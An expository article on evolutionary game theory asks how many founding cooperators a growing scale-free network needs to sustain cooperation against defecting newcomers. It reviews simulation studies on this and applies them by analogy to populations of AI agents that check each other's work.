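# Can a small group of cooperating AI agents at the hubs of a growing network keep cooperation going?

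## The game, the network and the question for AI agents

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when its members copy, or descend from, those who do well. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into biology in the 1970s. They replaced the perfectly rational players of classical game theory with populations in which successful strategies become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two readings of the theory. A strategy can spread genetically, because its carriers have more offspring, or culturally, because individuals imitate others who earn more, which takes very little intelligence.

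Cooperation has long been a puzzle because helpers give something up, while those who take help without giving any do better. If individuals imitate those who do better, helpers should disappear. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that helpers can survive on a grid where each individual meets only its neighbours. Later work studied networks in which some members have far more contacts than others, and then networks that grow during the game.

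AI agents are software systems built on AI models that carry out tasks and deal with one another. Suppose thirty of them work together, and each uses part of its computing budget to check its partners' results. If the population then grows to ten thousand, and the newcomers may accept the checks but do none themselves, will the habit of checking survive? Gomez Portillo (2012) studied an abstract version of this problem in *Building Cooperative Networks*, where every newcomer was a free-rider. A founding group of about 100 cooperators, or about 20 under a different way of forming links, still kept cooperation going to a population of ten thousand.

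### The game

The payoffs for each encounter follow the donation form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator bears a cost c to give its neighbour a larger benefit b. A defector bears no cost and gives no benefit, but still receives b if its neighbour cooperates. The table lists the payoff to the agent in the row.

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | b − c | −c |
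| **Agent defects** | b | 0 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The higher the ratio r = b/c, the easier cooperation becomes.

Why does defection win when everyone meets everyone? Let x be the fraction of cooperators in the population. Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, gives the argument in two lines:

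- a defector earns xb on average;
- a cooperator earns xb − c on average.

Defectors earn c more than cooperators, whatever the value of x. If strategies spread in proportion to how far they beat the population average, x changes at the rate −cx(1 − x), which is negative until no cooperators remain. The population's average payoff is x(b − c), so it falls to zero, the lowest possible value, even though each agent that switches to defection raises its own payoff.

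Reciprocity, reputation and punishment are well-known ways to sustain cooperation, but they require agents that remember and respond. The network models leave these mechanisms out. Each agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects on all of them, and only the pattern of who meets whom can help cooperation survive.

Many of these models use a simpler "weak" game with one parameter. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, a defector who meets a cooperator gets the temptation T, which is larger than 1, and all other payoffs are 0. Szabó and Tőke use this version in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, following Nowak and May. It is more favourable to cooperators than the donation game. If the donation game is rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, the temptation becomes r/(r − 1), and a cooperator who meets a defector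 gets −1/(r − 1). For r = 3, those values are 1.5 and −0.5, so a cooperator with forty defecting neighbours loses 20 in a round, compared with nothing in the weak game with the same temptation.

That difference shows up in simulations. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, varied the temptation and the loss separately and found that the loss was the greater threat to cooperation. They also saw cooperators survive moderate losses on networks with a few very well-connected members, so *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks* goes too far in claiming that cooperation fails to emerge in the full game on such networks. Still, a threshold from the weak game shouldn't be applied to a setting where being exploited brings a loss.

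### The network

In the models, each agent is a node, and a link joins two agents that play the game with each other every round. An agent's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. A hub is an agent whose degree is far above average.

Hubs arise easily when a network grows. Barabási and Albert proposed the standard model of this in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). Newcomers arrive one at a time, each with m links, and each link goes to an existing agent with probability proportional to that agent's degree. This rule is called preferential attachment. Suppose three founders, Ann, Bob and Cat, are all linked to one another, so each has degree 2. Dan arrives with two links and attaches to Ann and Bob. Eve then attaches to Ann and Cat. Ann now has degree 4, Bob and Cat have 3, and Dan and Eve have 2, for a total of 14. The next newcomer's first link goes to Ann with probability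 4/14 and to Eve with probability 2/14. Ann leads because she was early and a little lucky, and her lead tends to grow because agents with more links are more likely to receive new ones.

Barabási and Albert calculated how many links an agent gains by joining early. At step t, an agent that joined at step s has about m√(t/s) links. With m = 2 and a network that has grown to ten thousand agents, the 25th agent to join has about 40 links, the 2,500th has about 4, and the latest has 2. Only about 25 of the ten thousand agents have more than 40 links. If newcomers attached at random instead, the 25th agent would still have more links than most, but only about 14.

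The resulting network is scale-free, which means that its degrees follow a power law: the share of agents with degree k falls off as k raised to a negative power. In this model the exponent is 3. Most reported real networks have an estimated exponent between 2 and 3, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), which also notes that preferential attachment affects a network's structure in ways besides the power law. For example, the oldest agents have the most links and tend to be linked to each other, which matters a good deal for cooperation. When Santos and colleagues shuffled the links at random while keeping every agent's degree the same, cooperators did worse.

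So the thirty founders of a network that grows this way are likely to become its hubs and one another's neighbours without anyone placing them there.

### Accumulated payoff and imitation

In most of these models, an agent's score for a round is its accumulated payoff, the sum over all its neighbours, so a hub adds up more payoffs than an agent with few neighbours. A cooperator with k neighbours, q of whom cooperate, scores bq − ck, while a defector in the same place scores bq.

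Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1. A founder with 40 neighbours, 30 of them cooperators, scores 90 − 40 = 50. A newly arrived defector with two links, both to cooperators, scores 6. The founder's total is more than eight times as large, even though the defector earns more per link (3 against 1.25). If both had the same number of links and the same number of defecting neighbours, the defector would always score higher. The founder scores higher here only because it has more links and the model adds up the payoffs from each link instead of averaging them.

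Scores matter because agents use them to decide whether to imitate a neighbour. After each round, an agent picks one of its neighbours at random and compares its own score, P, with the neighbour's, P′. Most of the literature uses one of two rules for this decision.

Under proportional imitation, the agent never copies a neighbour that scored the same or less. It copies a better-paid neighbour with probability

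(P′ − P) / (K × (b + c)),

where K is the larger of the two agents' degrees. The denominator is the biggest gap that could possibly arise, and it keeps the probability from exceeding 1. (In the weak game, T takes the place of b + c.) If the new defector looks at the founder, it turns cooperator with probability 44/160, a little over a quarter. If the founder looks at the defector, nothing happens.

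The second is the Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from statistical physics. The agent copies the neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(P′ − P))),

where β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 scores are irrelevant and the agent tosses a coin. As β grows very large, the agent always copies a better-paid neighbour and never a worse-paid one. In between it makes mistakes. With β = 0.1 the defector copies the founder 98.8 per cent of the time, and the founder copies the defector 1.2 per cent of the time. With β = 0.01 the figures are 61 and 39 per cent, and the founder's large lead protects it rather poorly. Szabó and Tőke used a rule of this form to let irrational choices in, and it remains a common choice: *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) includes it among the usual ways to model evolution in a population.

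The important difference between the rules is that under the Fermi rule a player can mistakenly copy a neighbour with a lower score. A hub cooperator that outscores all its neighbours never switches to defection under proportional imitation, but under the Fermi rule it runs a small risk of switching in every round. Gomez Portillo (2012), in *Cooperation and its evolution in growing systems with cultural reproduction*, compared the two rules on growing networks. The results were similar when selection was strong, but when it was weak, cooperation needed a higher ratio r and a larger founding group.

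Both rules also assume that the agent that may change its strategy chooses whom to look at. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, show that a hub's influence is very different under overwriting, where the sender moves first and replaces a neighbour's strategy with its own.

### What counts as sustaining cooperation

Studies that report sustained cooperation do not all measure the same thing, and some of their apparent disagreements come from this.

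The easiest test to pass is whether cooperators are a majority when the network reaches its final size. Gomez Portillo ran 500 simulations for each size of founding group, let defectors join until the network had ten thousand agents, and counted the runs in which more than half of the agents were cooperators at the end. He calls the share of such runs a fixation probability. Survival probability is a better name, because defectors may still be a large minority, whereas fixation in biology means that one type has taken over the whole population.

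A harder test is whether cooperation survives after the network stops growing. In *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008) grew networks to a thousand agents using the weak game and proportional imitation, then continued the game with no new arrivals. Cooperation rose further when the temptation was below about 2.5 and died out when it was above. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) repeated the exercise with the donation game and the Fermi rule, and cooperation decayed after growth stopped. Measuring cooperation only when the last agent joined would have missed these changes.

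The strictest test is takeover of the whole population, which biologists call fixation. As a baseline, Traulsen and Hauert show that in a well-mixed population of fixed size where scores do not influence copying, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its initial share, or 0.3 per cent for thirty cooperators among ten thousand. But takeover is the wrong test while defectors keep arriving. Gomez Portillo notes that such a population can become all defectors and stay that way, and can never settle into full cooperation because another defector will arrive. Once growth stops, the Fermi rule guarantees that one strategy eventually disappears, though this can take an extremely long time.

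An average does not show these distinctions. A reported cooperation level of 60 per cent may mean that six runs in ten ended in full cooperation and the other four in none. It may also mean that cooperators and defectors coexisted in every run, with cooperators at 60 per cent. Poncela and colleagues point out this ambiguity in the 2009 paper. Someone who runs a single population of AI agents faces a four-in-ten chance of total failure in the first case, and a milder but persistent problem with defectors in the second.

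### From nodes to AI agents

In a population of AI agents, a node stands for one running agent, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools and whatever it has stored. A link stands for a repeated interaction, such as two agents regularly passing each other results or requests. An agent that hands out work to hundreds of others is a hub. The benefit and the cost could be computing time, effort spent on checking, or information that is useful to a partner and takes work to produce.

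An agent's strategy is whatever governs its conduct towards its partners. It may be the policy that training has built into the model's weights, the prompt that an operator has written, or a memory that the agent keeps and rereads. Imitation requires a strategy that can change, and these three change in different ways. An agent can revise its memory after a single exchange, and a prompt changes when someone edits it. Further training changes the weights for every agent that runs on the updated model, whereas in imitation one node copies one neighbour.

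The game's payoffs are harder to apply to AI agents. A simulated agent knows its neighbour's exact total for the round, whereas an AI agent may see only a finished task or a posted score. Experiments would be needed to find out whether an AI agent would drop its own way of working for that of a more successful neighbour. The simulated agents also treat all their neighbours alike and keep no record of who helped them, while an AI agent with a memory can refuse to check the work of a partner that never checks anything in return.

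## How many founding cooperators a growing network needs

Gomez Portillo's two models from 2012 both start with a network of cooperators and then add only defectors. He chose this as the worst case, since at least some real newcomers would presumably cooperate. The models differ mainly in how a newcomer gets its links, and this difference changes the size of the founding group needed from about a hundred agents to a handful.

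### One run of the model

In *Cooperation and its evolution in growing systems with cultural reproduction*, Gomez Portillo grows each network in these steps:

1. A core of m agents starts the network.
2. Cooperators join one at a time, each with m links, until the founding group has the size he wants to test.
3. From then on every newcomer is a defector. It also brings m links, which it attaches by preferential attachment or, in a separate set of runs, at random.
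4. Each time the population has grown by the fraction g, usually 0.001, all agents play the donation game with their neighbours and add up their payoffs. Each then looks at one random neighbour and may copy it under the Fermi rule.
5. In the tests of founding groups, the run ends at 10,000 agents.

The founders get no special protection. A newcomer chooses its neighbours without regard to their strategy or score, and a founder can switch to defection like any other agent.

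The fraction g sets how fast the network grows relative to imitation. At g = 0.001, the population doubles about every 700 rounds, so a network with 100 founders takes about 4,600 rounds to reach 10,000 agents. When it has 1,000 agents, one defector arrives per round. At g = 0.05, the same growth would take fewer than a hundred rounds.

### The ratio that cooperation needs

To find out how large r must be, Gomez Portillo started with 5,000 cooperators, so that early bad luck could not decide the outcome, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. He found a sharp threshold, at about r = 2.9 with preferential attachment and higher with random attachment. Almost everyone cooperates above the threshold, while the newcomers' strategy takes over the whole network below it.

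The number of links per newcomer, m, makes little difference to this threshold, even at m = 32. This is unusual, because on static networks cooperation gets much harder as agents have more neighbours. He explains that doubling m doubles the payoff of a defecting newcomer, but also doubles the payoffs of the cooperators around it. A new defector whose neighbours all cooperate earns mb, and agents have about 2m neighbours on average, because each newcomer adds m links and each link has two ends.

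Gomez Portillo concludes that growth makes cooperation much easier than it is on static networks, but growth is not the only difference between the cases he compares. Studies of static networks usually make a random half of the agents cooperators, whereas his networks start with only cooperators and keep them in the best-connected positions. *Towards a model of the human society* (Gomez Portillo, 2013) uses a different copying rule, under which an agent considers all its neighbours instead of just one. It too reports that cooperation needs a far higher ratio on a network that has already formed, especially one with many links, but it gives no figures.

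Poncela and colleagues ran a cleaner control in their growth model. They took finished networks, kept every link, and assigned cooperation and defection at random, each to half of the nodes. Cooperation did not reach any significant level, although it had been fairly high while the same kind of network was growing. So the network's shape is not enough by itself. Cooperators must also either hold the right positions or start as more than half of the population, and this control cannot show which.

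Even above the threshold, defection can spread among poorly connected agents, but it stops when it reaches agents with enough links. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and m = 4, and a new defector attaches to four cooperators, which gives it a score of 12. One of the four is a founder with 40 other neighbours, all cooperators, so it scores 120 − 41 = 79. The other three have only five other cooperating neighbours each, so they score 15 − 6 = 9 and may well copy the newcomer. But neighbours that switch stop giving the newcomer anything, and if all three switch, its score falls from 12 to 3. Meanwhile, the newcomer looks at the founder once every four rounds on average, and with β = 1 it is then practically certain to copy the founder.

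Cooperation can therefore also survive a temporary fall in r. Defection starts to spread when r drops below the threshold, but Gomez Portillo found that cooperation comes back if r rises again before the best-connected agents have switched to defecting.

### When a cooperator outscores the newcomer

How many neighbours are enough? Take a cooperator with k neighbours, all of them cooperators, and let a defector attach to it with a single link. The cooperator now receives kb and pays (k + 1)c, because it helps the newcomer as well. The newcomer receives b and pays nothing. The cooperator scores higher if

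kb − (k + 1)c > b,

which rearranges to

r > (k + 1)/(k − 1).

A cooperator with two other neighbours therefore needs a ratio above 3, and one with three needs a ratio above 2. With only one other neighbour, no ratio is high enough, because both agents receive b and only the cooperator gives anything up.

Gomez Portillo's simulations of the 2013 model show steps at these values. The share of cooperators steps up slightly at r = 2 and r = 3 when m is 2, and at r = 2 when m is 3. With more links per newcomer, the steps fade because a defector is less likely to be attached to a cooperator with so few neighbours.

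Gomez Portillo states the condition for a newcomer with one link. The extension to m links is not his, but it takes only the same arithmetic. A newcomer with m links, all to cooperators, scores mb, so the cooperator is ahead if

r > (k + 1)/(k − m).

| Cooperating neighbours k | Ratio needed, m = 1 | Ratio needed, m = 2 | Ratio needed, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | none is enough | none is enough |
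| 3 | 2 | 4 | none is enough |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.14 |

At r = 3.5 and m = 4, a cooperator with six neighbours besides the newcomer ties with a defecting newcomer, and one with seven beats it. To withstand a single defector, a cooperator therefore needs somewhat more links than the newcomer brought, but it doesn't have to be a hub.

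The formula also roughly explains why m hardly affects the threshold. For a cooperator with the average 2m neighbours, the condition becomes r > 2 + 1/m, or r > 2.25 for m = 4 and r > 2.03 for m = 32. The simulated threshold of 2.9 is higher, probably because most agents have fewer links than the average. By Barabási and Albert's formula, only the first quarter of the agents to join have 2m links or more.

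If newcomers start with one link instead, the same average cooperator needs only r > (2m + 1)/(2m − 1), or 1.29 for m = 4, and this falls towards 1 as m grows. Gomez Portillo reports that in simulations where links form one at a time, the critical ratio also approaches 1, the lowest value at which cooperation is worthwhile at all, as the average number of links increases.

All of this assumes the cooperator has only one defecting neighbour. A founder that becomes a hub collects many, since every newcomer starts as a defector. A cooperator with k cooperating neighbours and d defecting ones loses (k + d)c from its score, and it scores higher than a newcomer with m links as long as d is smaller than r(k − m) − k. With k = 20 and m = 4, it can have up to 35 defecting neighbours and still score higher if r = 3.5, or up to 11 if r = 2. A hub's links to newcomers lower its score until those newcomers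 start to cooperate, and then raise it.

### Founders become hubs by being early

As in any network that grows by preferential attachment, the founders become hubs because they join first. In *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, Barabási, Albert and Jeong derive how fast an agent's number of links grows. After t arrivals, the degrees of all agents add up to about 2mt, so an agent with k links receives any given new link with probability k/(2mt). The next newcomer brings m links, so the agent's expected gain is k/(2t), which is proportional to the links it already has. Treating this gain as a growth rate and solving for k gives the square-root growth described earlier, m√(t/s) for an agent that joined at step s. With random attachment, every agent expects to gain about m/t links per arrival, so its degree grows only with the logarithm of t.

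In a network with 100 founders and m = 4 that has grown to 10,000 agents, these formulas give the last founder to join 40 links under preferential attachment, and the founders an average of 80. Under random attachment, the figures are about 22 and 26. The founders are 1 per cent of the population in both cases, but they hold 10 per cent of all link ends under preferential attachment and a little over 3 per cent under random attachment. Their smaller lead over the newcomers under random attachment fits the higher ratio that cooperation needs there.

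The founders cannot convert every newcomer directly, however. When the network has 1,000 agents, about 78 per cent of newcomers have at least one founder among their four neighbours, but by 10,000 agents only about a third do. Most late arrivals can learn to cooperate only from agents that arrived as defectors and later converted, so for most of the run these converts have to keep cooperation spreading.

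Evidence is mixed on whether being early matters as much outside the model. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) calculated how many more citations the first papers in a field should receive if citations follow preferential attachment, and he found an advantage of about that size in several fields. He also notes that earlier researchers looked for the same effect in web data and found none.

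Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, reviews measurements on many networks and is more sceptical. Older nodes do have more links, but the correlation is not strong, and most new links do not necessarily go to old nodes. Nodes of the same age also differ far more in their number of links than the model predicts. One reason is that nodes become less attractive to new links as they age. In citation data, the rate at which a paper with a given number of citations attracts new ones falls roughly with the square of its age. Another reason is that some nodes may be more attractive than others, a quality network researchers call fitness.

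In a network like that, later arrivals could displace a founding group. The models don't capture this risk because they give newcomers no way to become popular quickly. If an unusually attractive defector joined and gathered forty cooperating neighbours before changing its strategy, it would have a hub's score, and its neighbours would have a strong reason to copy it.

### The cooperative seed

To find the smallest founding group that works, Gomez Portillo fixed r just above the threshold and measured how often cooperators kept their majority in 500 runs at each group size. This survival probability rises steeply with group size and soon reaches 1. He calls the smallest group that reaches 1 the cooperative seed, though a group that succeeds in all 500 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or one run in 170.

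In *Cooperation and its emergence in growing systems with cultural reproduction*, an earlier version of the same work, Gomez Portillo (2011) ran this test with half of the newcomers as cooperators. This makes the test easier, because half of the newcomers already cooperate when they join. He wrote that the conclusions did not depend on the share of cooperators among newcomers.

In *Building Cooperative Networks*, his other model of 2012, he set r at 3.5 and compared three ways of forming links:

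- If a newcomer attaches all m links at once, the seed has about 100 agents.
- If links form one at a time, so that a newcomer starts with a single link, the seed has about 20.
- If agents also get to copy each other between one link and the next, the seed is about as small as the initial core.

In the one-at-a-time version, the network still gains m links for every newcomer, so the average degree is unchanged. One link connects the newcomer to an agent chosen by preferential attachment, and each of the others connects a randomly chosen agent to one chosen by preferential attachment. A new defector therefore has only one neighbour to exploit, and that neighbour usually has many other neighbours.

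The extra rounds of copying help for a related reason. A defector with one neighbour looks at that neighbour every round, while a defector with four looks at each of them in only a quarter of the rounds. A defector whose only neighbour is a well-connected cooperator will therefore probably switch to cooperating before its second link forms.

Starting with few links can matter more than having large hubs. Using the copying rule from his 2013 paper, Gomez Portillo compared preferential attachment with all links made at once to a network in which links formed one at a time between random agents. The random network needed a lower ratio, even though its much smaller differences in degree should have made cooperation harder.

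The seed of founding cooperators has to be larger when selection is weak. Gomez Portillo found that it also has to be larger when newcomers bring more links, although the critical ratio barely changes.

This may be because a very small network with a large m is almost fully linked. Ten agents can have at most 45 links between them. A network of ten grown from a fully linked core has 17 links if m is 2, 30 if m is 4, and 44 if m is 8. In the last case almost everyone meets everyone, and defectors always win under those conditions. A network with a large m must therefore grow further before any agent can have many more links than a newcomer.

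This is the main reason why small networks are fragile. Suppose five founders are all linked to one another, and a defector arrives with four links. The defector and each founder it attaches to have four cooperating neighbours, but only the founder gives up some of its payoff to cooperate, so no value of r can give the founder the higher payoff. Small networks also have less room to absorb an invasion. One that takes over thirty agents is a local setback in a network of a thousand, but it ends cooperation in a network of thirty.

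Because the danger comes mostly at the beginning, the seed is better measured as a number of agents than as a share of the final population. Gomez Portillo found that the critical ratio does not depend on the size of the network once it has outgrown its founding group. By this reasoning, a hundred founders, who make up 1 per cent of a network of ten thousand agents, should also be enough for a hundred thousand, though he did not test the seed in networks of that size.

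Gomez Portillo attributes an all-cooperator founding group to chance. If each early arrival cooperates with probability one half, the probability that all of them cooperate is about 1 in 10³⁰ for a group of 100, one in a million for 20, and one in sixteen for four. For a group of 100, this is too unlikely to be a plausible explanation. Smaller groups sometimes survive too, so the true odds are better than these, but whether chance is a plausible origin still depends on how links form. Someone who sets up a population deliberately can choose the founders instead of relying on chance.

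### Growth that is too fast

Even a large seed fails if defectors arrive faster than they can be converted. Gomez Portillo reports that this happens when too many join between two rounds of copying, and that no value of r then lets cooperation spread in the long run. He does not give the growth rate at which this starts. Simulating fast growth takes a lot of computation, because the network has to become much larger before its level of cooperation settles.

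A simple calculation shows why there must be a limit. Suppose a defector switches to cooperation with probability p in each round, and no cooperator ever switches back. Once the shares settle, defectors make up g/(g + p) of the population just before each round. If p is 0.2, that is 0.5 per cent at g = 0.001, 20 per cent at g = 0.05 and 50 per cent at g = 0.2. The real situation is worse, because some cooperators do switch to defection and p falls as defectors make up more of newcomers' neighbours.

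The hubs are under the same pressure. Under preferential attachment, an agent with k links gains about gk/2 new neighbours per round. A founder with 40 links therefore gets a new defector every round at g = 0.05, but only every fifty rounds at g = 0.001, which leaves plenty of time for the previous one to switch to cooperating.

In simulations of the 2013 model, Gomez Portillo found that cooperation survived across a wide range of growth rates below the limit. The critical ratio was the same for every g up to 0.05, at which the population doubles in about 14 rounds. Faster growth within that range only lowered the share of cooperators, as the balance above suggests. Those runs started with 1,000 cooperators, so they do not show whether a seed of 20 or 100 would survive such growth.

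As growth slows and g approaches zero, the whole population cooperates after each round. Gomez Portillo adds in the 2011 version that the last defectors disappear if growth stops and copying continues. In the donation game of Poncela and colleagues, by contrast, cooperation decayed after the last arrival. Their newcomers attach by payoff and include cooperators, so a steady supply of them helped sustain cooperation. In Gomez Portillo's networks, new arrivals only hinder cooperation.

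Some evidence from people suggests that the speed of growth matters. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) had laboratory groups play a public-good game, in which members decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and controlled how fast new members joined. Slow growth led both existing members and newcomers to cooperate more than fast growth did. People in such a game can respond to what others contribute, which the simulated agents cannot, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the model's mechanism.

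### Assumptions behind the seed sizes

The figures of 100 and 20 hold for agents that change strategy only by copying a neighbour, so none ever turns defector spontaneously. The lack of such spontaneous changes, which biologists call mutations, is the most serious omission, because a single mutation can put a defector on a hub. Gomez Portillo acknowledges in the 2013 paper that his 2012 networks need a very high ratio to withstand mutations among their best-connected members.

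Agents never leave the network either, so founders keep their links for good, and their lead in links over later arrivals can only grow. The founders' strategies therefore decide whether the network ends up cooperating or defecting. *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks* reports that every simulated network that grew from defectors without losing any agents ended up with defection everywhere, while all the networks that also lost agents became cooperative.

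Nothing limits a hub's total score, and a cap on it would remove much of the founders' advantage. The ratio r also stays the same at every network size. Gomez Portillo points out that a constant r may be wrong where resources are limited, and that this could matter most while the network is small.

Some of his other simplifications make the test harder for the founders. Newcomers can exploit their neighbours at full strength from their first round, and others can copy them at once. He suggests that young agents in nature are weaker than their parents and not yet able to reproduce, both of which would help the founders.

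Strategies are also unconditional. If founders could withhold help from neighbours that give nothing back, a new defector would earn less from the start and a hub would not lose payoff by helping dozens of them. We cannot tell from these models how much smaller the seed would then be.

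## What happens when newcomers connect to the highest earners

Newcomers in Gomez Portillo's networks ignore earnings when they choose whom to link to, so a founder with many links keeps attracting more even while defectors exploit it. In the 2008 model of Poncela and colleagues, newcomers prefer the agents that scored highest in the last round, and defectors often became the largest hubs in the simulations. A cooperating founder's many links give it a far higher total than any recent arrival, but a defector with the same cooperating neighbours scores even higher.

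### Attachment by score

The network starts with three cooperators, all linked to one another. Agents then arrive one at a time, each with two links and an equal chance of being a cooperator or a defector. After every ten arrivals, all agents play the weak game with their neighbours, and each may then copy a neighbour under proportional imitation. A network therefore reaches 1,000 agents in about 100 rounds, whereas Gomez Portillo's networks usually took thousands of rounds to grow.

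Agent i receives a given new link with probability

(1 − ε + εfᵢ) / Σⱼ(1 − ε + εfⱼ),

where fᵢ is its score in the last round and the sum runs over all agents in the network. The parameter ε sets how much scores matter. At ε = 0 every agent is equally likely to get the link. At ε = 0.5, an agent with a score of 10 is 11 times as likely to get it as an agent with a score of 0, and at ε = 0.99 it is 991 times as likely. Poncela and colleagues keep ε just below 1. At exactly 1, an agent with no score could never receive a link, and the formula would break down if everyone scored zero.

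Miller and Knowles (2016) object in *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks* that a newcomer would have to know every agent's score, which is unlikely in nature. A population with a public ranking would easily meet that requirement.

At any given temptation, cooperation rose as ε increased and scores mattered more. With a small ε, the degree distribution fell off exponentially and no large hubs appeared, while with ε near 1 the network became scale-free. Large hubs cannot form without cooperation, because defectors score nothing against each other. If everyone defected, all scores would be zero and newcomers would choose their neighbours at random.

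The level of cooperation also depends on the temptation T. Few cooperators were left at the end of growth when T was above about 2.5. When Miller and Knowles reran the model for *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, cooperators could take over a whole network at T between 1 and 1.6. At T = 2.2, ten runs with identical settings ended with very different levels of cooperation, and defectors took over some of them completely. Extending the runs to 200,000 rounds did not make the results converge. Runs that happened to have more cooperators when growth stopped tended to finish with more.

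The effect of attachment by score also depends on the founders' strategy. In Miller and Knowles's 2016 paper, it produced more cooperation than random attachment when the three founders cooperated, but less when they defected and the temptation payoff T was below 1.3. Three linked defectors earn nothing from one another, but each earns T from every cooperator that attaches to it, while the cooperator earns nothing. The founders are soon the only agents with a score above zero, so under attachment by score the next newcomers also attach to them and learn to defect. Under random attachment, some newcomers link to each other instead and can form a group of cooperators away from the founders.

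### Why hubs defect

Poncela and colleagues found that when the network finished growing, the cooperators were mostly agents with a middling number of links. Hubs were less likely to cooperate when the temptation to defect was higher. This was unexpected because earlier studies had found cooperators on the hubs of scale-free networks that do not grow.

Poncela and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. An agent with q cooperating neighbours scores q if it cooperates and Tq if it defects. When ε is close to 1, agents gain new links almost in proportion to their scores, so a defector gains them about T times as fast as a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Ten newcomers join between rounds and bring 20 links, half of them from cooperators. An agent with score f can therefore expect about 10f/F new cooperating neighbours per round, where F is the sum of all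 scores in the network.

Suppose T = 2, F = 2,000 and q = 50. A cooperator in this position gains one new cooperating neighbour every four rounds, and a defector gains one every two. Each new cooperating neighbour raises an agent's score, which attracts more newcomers, so the defector's lead keeps growing.

A defecting hub undermines itself because its neighbours copy it and then stop giving it anything, but this happens slowly enough for new cooperators to replace them. A newcomer with two links looks at the hub in half of the rounds. Under proportional imitation, it then copies the hub with probability roughly q/k, the share of the hub's neighbours that cooperate, so the hub converts cooperators more slowly as this share falls. When the share is one fifth, a cooperating newcomer lasts about ten rounds before it copies the hub, and in that time another hundred agents join the network.

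A follow-up by Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs* (2009), compares this kind of exploitation to a pyramid scheme. The hub gets its earnings from recruits, and more keep arriving while the network grows.

Agents with a moderate number of links rarely receive new ones, so the strategies around them have time to settle much as they would on a network that has stopped growing. On such a network, cooperators with a moderate number of links do well. Cooperators also protect each other by forming clusters. A defecting newcomer with m links to cooperators scores mT, and a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours scores k, so the cooperator scores more if k > mT. With m = 2 and T = 1.5, it needs at least four cooperating neighbours.

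New cooperators that join a cluster strengthen it and raise its members' scores, which attracts more newcomers. But a newcomer that attaches to a defecting hub will probably copy it and end up with no score and no new links.

The three founders do not meet this condition at the start. Each has two cooperating neighbours and scores 2, while a defector that attaches to two of them scores 2T. They are therefore much less secure as hubs than under ordinary preferential attachment, where an early agent keeps its advantage whatever it or its rivals earn.

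Whether hubs defect also depends on the game. In *Coordination and growth* (2011), Starnini, Sánchez and colleagues used the same growth rule with the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best by doing what the other does. A cooperator gets 1 from a cooperating neighbour, and a defector gets less. By the reasoning above, a cooperating hub should therefore grow faster than a defecting one, and in the standard version of the game the hubs always cooperated. Defecting hubs appeared when the researchers added 1 to every payoff. This leaves the incentives in each encounter unchanged but lets defectors earn from one another, so a defector with many defecting neighbours could also attract newcomers.

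### After the last arrival

If defecting hubs depend on newcomers, they should lose their position when newcomers stop coming, and in the 2008 model they often do. After growth stopped, cooperators spread to the well-connected agents and cooperation rose if T was below about 2.5. Above that, there were too few cooperators to convert the hubs, and cooperation died out.

The 2009 follow-up grew networks to 4,000 agents and continued the game for 10 million steps without new arrivals. At T = 2.2, most of the poorly connected agents soon became cooperators, but in some runs, some hubs were still defecting at the end. Defecting hubs almost never lasted when the temptation T was low, and they became much more common as it increased.

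Earlier work on networks of fixed size suggested that a defecting hub could not last. It would turn its neighbours into defectors, its score would fall to zero, and it would then copy the first neighbour that did well by cooperating. Poncela and colleagues give two reasons why this did not happen. Cooperators and defectors with the same number of links had very similar scores, which makes copying slow under proportional imitation. Hubs with opposite strategies were also seldom linked to each other. They shared many poorly connected neighbours, which kept switching between the two strategies.

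Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, had already proved that such a standoff can last forever. Their network has one defecting hub and one cooperating hub with no link between them. Both link to every member of a shared group. The cooperating hub also has n followers of its own, all cooperators, with no links to the shared group. In the weak game with proportional imitation, the proof goes as follows:

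- The defecting hub never switches. A cooperator in the shared group with q cooperating neighbours inside the group scores q + 1, where the extra 1 comes from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub gets T from this agent and from each of those q neighbours, so it scores at least T(q + 1), which is more.
- The cooperating hub never switches if it has enough followers. A defector in the shared group with at most k links inside the group scores no more than T(k + 1). The hub gets n from its followers alone, so it stays ahead if n > T(k + 1).
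- The shared group never settles, because each member always has a better-paid hub of the opposite strategy to copy.

With T = 2 and k = 3, the cooperating hub needs nine followers, while the defecting hub needs none. If being exploited also brings a loss s, the requirement rises to n > T(k + 1) + s × (size of the shared group). For s = 0.5 and a shared group of 100, the cooperating hub needs 59 followers. Without a cooperating hub, a defector linked to everyone eventually turns the whole population into defectors.

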